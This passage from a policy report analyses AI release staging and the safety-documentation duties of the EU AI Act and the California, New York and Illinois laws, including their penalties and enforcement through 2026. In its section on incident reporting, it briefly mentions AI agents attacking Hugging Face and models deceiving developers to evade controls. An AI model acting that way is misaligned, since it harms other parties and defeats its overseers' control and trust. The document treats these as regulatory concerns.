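The copy of GPT-2 that the Brown students published provides the best evidence about what OpenAI's delay achieved. For more than two months, anyone could download a model of the same size with broadly similar test scores, and OpenAI's monitoring still found no significant misuse. Publishing the largest version in August instead of November would probably have made little difference to misuse by amateurs. Publishing it in February might have mattered more, when fewer people had copied the model and detectors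 were less developed, but there is no way to test this.

The delay produced research, but OpenAI could have commissioned the surveys and published the sample texts without withholding anything. The strongest reason to credit staging is that partners examined the larger versions while OpenAI could still have changed its plans. In August it said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, might lead it to do so, but none of the findings did.

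Jack Clark worked on the release and later joined Anthropic. In a retrospective essay that Willison quotes, he compared the decision to investing, where someone can correctly predict what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. If a developer restricts a model several years too early, people may take the developer's next warning less seriously.

Researchers could gather better evidence about the benefits of restricted access. When a company has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose at random who gets the model first. Researchers could then compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups repaired over the following months. The company would lose very little, because it has to admit applicants in some order anyway.

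Harm is more difficult to study because nobody can randomly assign attackers. Researchers could instead measure how harm changes when an open model catches up with a restricted one. Suppose monthly reports of a scam that depends on fluent writing rise from 1,000 to 1,500, while reports of similar scams that don't depend on it rise from 1,000 to 1,300. If the two would otherwise have grown equally, the open model added about 200 reports a month, and restriction had been preventing roughly that many. One case could easily mislead because other things change at the same time, but a similar pattern across several models and kinds of harm would be convincing.

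Developers could make such studies much easier by stating at launch which harms they expect a restriction to prevent, how they will measure those harms, and what result would lead them to lift the restriction. OpenAI's list of possible misuses in February 2019 was a start, but it had no numbers to check it against. Developers also hold records of blocked requests and suspended accounts. Outside researchers with access to those records could see how many people tried to misuse a restricted function and whether those people then turned to an open model.

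## Whether the law should require safety documentation

A company that voluntarily explains its release decisions can stop at any time, so the European Union and three American states now require some safety documentation. The dispute is over whether these requirements produce useful documents or only increase their number.

### Why supporters want a legal duty

The main argument for a legal duty is that voluntary disclosure tends to stop once it hurts a company's business. A developer that reports a fault gives customers a reason to leave, while a rival that never looked for the fault loses nothing. If every developer has to report, being candid puts none of them at a disadvantage.

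The record of voluntary reporting mostly supports this. In about two years, Google went from reporting on its data workers in detail to reporting nothing about them, and companies became much less willing to submit reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For many of the subjects that companies disclose least about, Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

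California's legislators reached a similar view. They found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public. The finding is in the state's main law on advanced models, *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of which is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

The law can also penalise false statements. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It also penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks, which companies were previously free to do.

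This protection is limited because the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and nothing in the law forbids that. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so breaking a promise that appears only in the policy might not break the law.

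The law does more about late and missing cards. In 2025, Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so the developer's label no longer matters. A report is due by the day the developer makes the model available for others to use. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model is exempt, and a developer might still try to claim that exemption for an "experimental" release.

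### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act covers the most companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. Open models can be exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

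Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The Code's Model Documentation Form records facts such as the model's size, training data, computing power and energy use, and is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model. In the Code's Safety and Security Model Report, the developer explains to the EU's AI Office how it assessed systemic risks and why it considers them acceptable. The developer has to publish a summary of that report only if this is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

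The state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53's wording. It exempts companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

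The table gives the duties of the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Main documents | Technical documentation, training summary, risk assessment | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit |
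| Official readers | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency, attorney general |
| What the public sees | Training summary, and sometimes a summary of the risk report | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
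| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Illinois incident deadlines come from Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference between the states is Illinois's audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes as the first in the United States. Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026) reports that companies must keep the unredacted report for as long as they offer the model, plus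 five years.

The laws differ far more in their penalties than in the documents they require. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to it, though fines for several violations would add up. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state fines are unlikely to change a large developer's decisions unless bad publicity comes with them.

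The state laws also leave out almost everything this report calls responsibility. They define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same numerical thresholds. A chatbot that gave thousands of people wrong medical doses, one at a time, would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

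SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require developers to report bias, energy use or how much they pay data workers. The EU does better by requiring developers to document energy use and how they looked for bias in the training data. But most of this documentation is available to regulators and not to the public, so it does little to help buyers compare models' energy use.

### One release under every set of rules

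OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 shows how the rules apply together. The company's revenue is far above $500 million, and training the model almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations.

In California, OpenAI had to publish a report by the day of release. The report must contain seven basic facts:

- the company's website
- a way to contact the company
- the release date
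- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- general restrictions on its use

Because OpenAI is a large developer, the report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report, so the GPT-6.2 card could satisfy the law without a separate document.

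SB 53 requires much less than readers need to check a claim. Developers must provide only summaries of the assessments and their results, not the test details specified in the STREAM standard. A developer could comply while leaving out nearly everything that makes a test repeatable.

If OpenAI offers the model in the EU, it also needs the technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. Because it has signed the code, it would use the Model Documentation Form and send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. That report should contain more of the reasoning behind the release than California requires OpenAI to publish, but far fewer people can read it.

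New York's law was not yet in force when OpenAI released the model. If the release had come seven weeks later, OpenAI would have owed the public the same report as in California, and the same card would have been enough. It would also have needed a current statement on file with the state. Under the New York State Senate's text, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and all large developers must share the cost of the office that oversees them. Illinois would add nothing about this model until 2028, when auditors start checking whether the company complies.

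Which federal rules apply to OpenAI depends on whether it sells to the government and which agreements it signs. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued purchasing guidance to implement the July 2025 order on ideological neutrality. The guidance asks companies selling language models to federal agencies for model or system cards, but it doesn't apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The accord cannot be enforced in court and adds no public document about GPT-6.2 Astra.

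SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models used internally, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, usually every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public learned why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra only because the company chose to explain.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. As far as anyone has reported, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 wasn't close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under California's definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A law meant to warn officials about dangerous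 models should probably cover a real attack on another company, even if the damage is small.

### What the duties cost

Critics say that paperwork takes money and staff away from safety work, and that large companies can bear it more easily than small ones. The point about small companies is weak against SB 53. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that one of its models took 6 × 10^23 operations to train, about a 170th of the law's threshold, so the law would not apply to it. A developer that crosses the threshold but earns less than $500 million must report serious incidents, but it has to publish only the seven basic facts about each model.

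If the framework, reports and filings occupied ten people at $300,000 each, a large developer would spend $3 million. That would be 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and much less for OpenAI or Google. These companies were already writing frameworks and cards, so the added cost should be lower.

The objection is stronger against laws that cover more developers. California's AB 2013 requires anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a summary of its training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to disclose proprietary datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model may know little about the original data and have nobody to write the summary.

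SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, but the developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. METR's work at Anthropic showed, however, that the redacted material can be the most informative part.

### Whether lawyers will write the reports

A legal duty to document safety could make cards longer and less candid. A safety team writing voluntarily may admit that a result surprised it, but when the law requires the card, a lawyer will see that admission as a statement that could lead to a penalty. The duty could also encourage vague summaries, which are harder to prove false than precise estimates.

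Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* suggests that lawyers will at least be closely involved. The checklist tells companies' top lawyers to establish the transparency reports, set internal rules for identifying incidents and define terms the law leaves open. One of those terms is "discover", and the 15 days for reporting an incident begin when the company discovers it. A company that says it "discovered" an incident only after a long investigation could delay its report by weeks.

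The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should make honest mistakes less risky. It would help more if companies trusted it, but they can't know how courts will interpret it until someone brings a case. Regulators could also ask for specific figures, such as sample sizes and confidence intervals, which are hard to state vaguely.

### Whether rules freeze immature tests

A law that requires a specific test may keep companies running it long after researchers have found a better one. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. They add that most standards for managing AI risk predate these models, and that some newer safety practices conflict with established risk management.

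This is a good reason not to write benchmarks into a statute, but none of the four laws does that. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds and tests. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called this "a very light-touch approach". The drawback is that a company with weak tests can comply by describing them accurately.

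The law is more rigid about computing power. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less training, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss them. California's legislators expected this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's new office can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so it can change some details without a new statute.

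Audits carry a different version of this risk. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, warn that they could become "a checkbox exercise". An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing profession time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. California legislators dropped the requirement, and Illinois then adopted one that starts in 2028.

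Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws from September 2026 that require people who audit compliance with state AI laws to register from 2029 and avoid conflicts of interest. California still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce their liability. Illinois will require audits a year before California requires auditors to register, and the first audits could be poor.

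### Whether state laws conflict

Companies complain about a patchwork of state laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) addresses this concern by advising developers to fit the Illinois rules into programmes they may already have for California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws similar enough to have become a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

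The second view fits the texts better. Much of the RAISE Act repeats SB 53 word for word, and one system card can satisfy both. Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. An incident report filed within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The main burden is filing with several agencies and tracking small differences, such as whether the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident or from when it has good reason to believe one happened.

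This could change if more states pass laws with incompatible definitions. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic backed SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing while telling states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A federal law with similar duties would address the complaint about the patchwork, but blocking the state laws without replacing them would return developers to voluntary reporting.

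### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission has done the most visible work. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and fine companies, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

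The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 instead says the replies of more than 30 companies were about safety and security. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right for at least some of them, since he represents companies that deal with the office.

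The second set shows what a duty achieves without enforcement. The obligation to publish training summaries had applied to new models for a year, yet dozens of companies had published none. Some may not have been late, because developers have longer to document models they released before August 2025. But the pattern suggests that many waited until someone could fine them.

On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declared the AI Act "fully enforced" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission has raised a recall over specific incidents. "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, because the Commission had mostly used its powers to ask questions. Arab 48 notes that a request for information doesn't establish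 a violation. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October and doesn't appear to have fined any model developer under these rules by early December.

California's law, SB 53, has produced fewer public results. Wiener said in February 2026, when it had been in force for about a month, that it was too soon to judge. The attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under it since. Outsiders can't tell whether developers have complied or violations have gone undetected, because incident reports and assessments of internal use are confidential. The first public evidence should come from a yearly summary of incidents, without company names, that the Office of Emergency Services must start producing in January 2027.

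### Whether the documents have improved

Developers have published long documents since SB 53 took effect, but some, such as Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, were still hard to interpret, and the law didn't prevent the worst omissions of 2026. The best disclosures that year went beyond what the law required. For example, SB 53 didn't require the confidence interval and refitted trend that made Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 easier to check.

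Any improvement is also hard to attribute to the law. The largest developers were publishing cards before 2026, and European duties, outside evaluators and public alarm about incidents all increased during the same period. A better test would apply one standard to cards from before and after the law. Reed and colleagues graded three reports from the spring of 2025 against STREAM, and someone could grade the same companies' later reports the same way.

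### Comparing the laws

Researchers could estimate the effect of SB 53 by comparing the items it requires in a card with similar items it doesn't. Comparing users in California with users in Texas wouldn't work, because a developer publishes the same card for both. Suppose that before the law, cards gave adequate detail on 40% of each group of items. If the figures rose to 70% for the required items and 50% for the others, the law would have added about 20 percentage points beyond the general improvement. If both rose to 60%, it would have added nothing. Researchers should also check whether companies had moved effort from the optional items to the required ones, which would exaggerate the law's effect.

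California relies mainly on public documents, while the EU relies more on confidential ones. The AI Office could test how much the confidential documents add by giving some experts only a model's public card and others the confidential report as well, then comparing their conclusions about the safeguards. If the two groups often disagreed, the public documents would be missing something important. If they rarely did, the confidential report would add work without much benefit.

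Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will provide evidence on self-reporting. Researchers could calculate what share of the claims in companies' public reports the auditors contradicted or couldn't support. A high share would mean that California is wrong to rely on companies' own accounts, but a low share would be reassuring only if the auditors had enough access to find a false claim.

The two states' deadlines for reporting incidents are more practical to compare. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours could send California a fuller report up to 15 days after discovering it. Officials could record how they responded to each report, and whether the earlier one led them to act sooner or just contained more errors.

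Settling the dispute about burden requires records of the staff hours spent on each document. Companies could supply these, separating work they already did from work the law added. If compliance takes a few thousand hours a year and readers find real errors in the documents, the objection that the law is too burdensome fails for large developers. If most of the added hours go to lawyers and the required sections become vaguer, legislators should ask for fewer documents and more specific figures.
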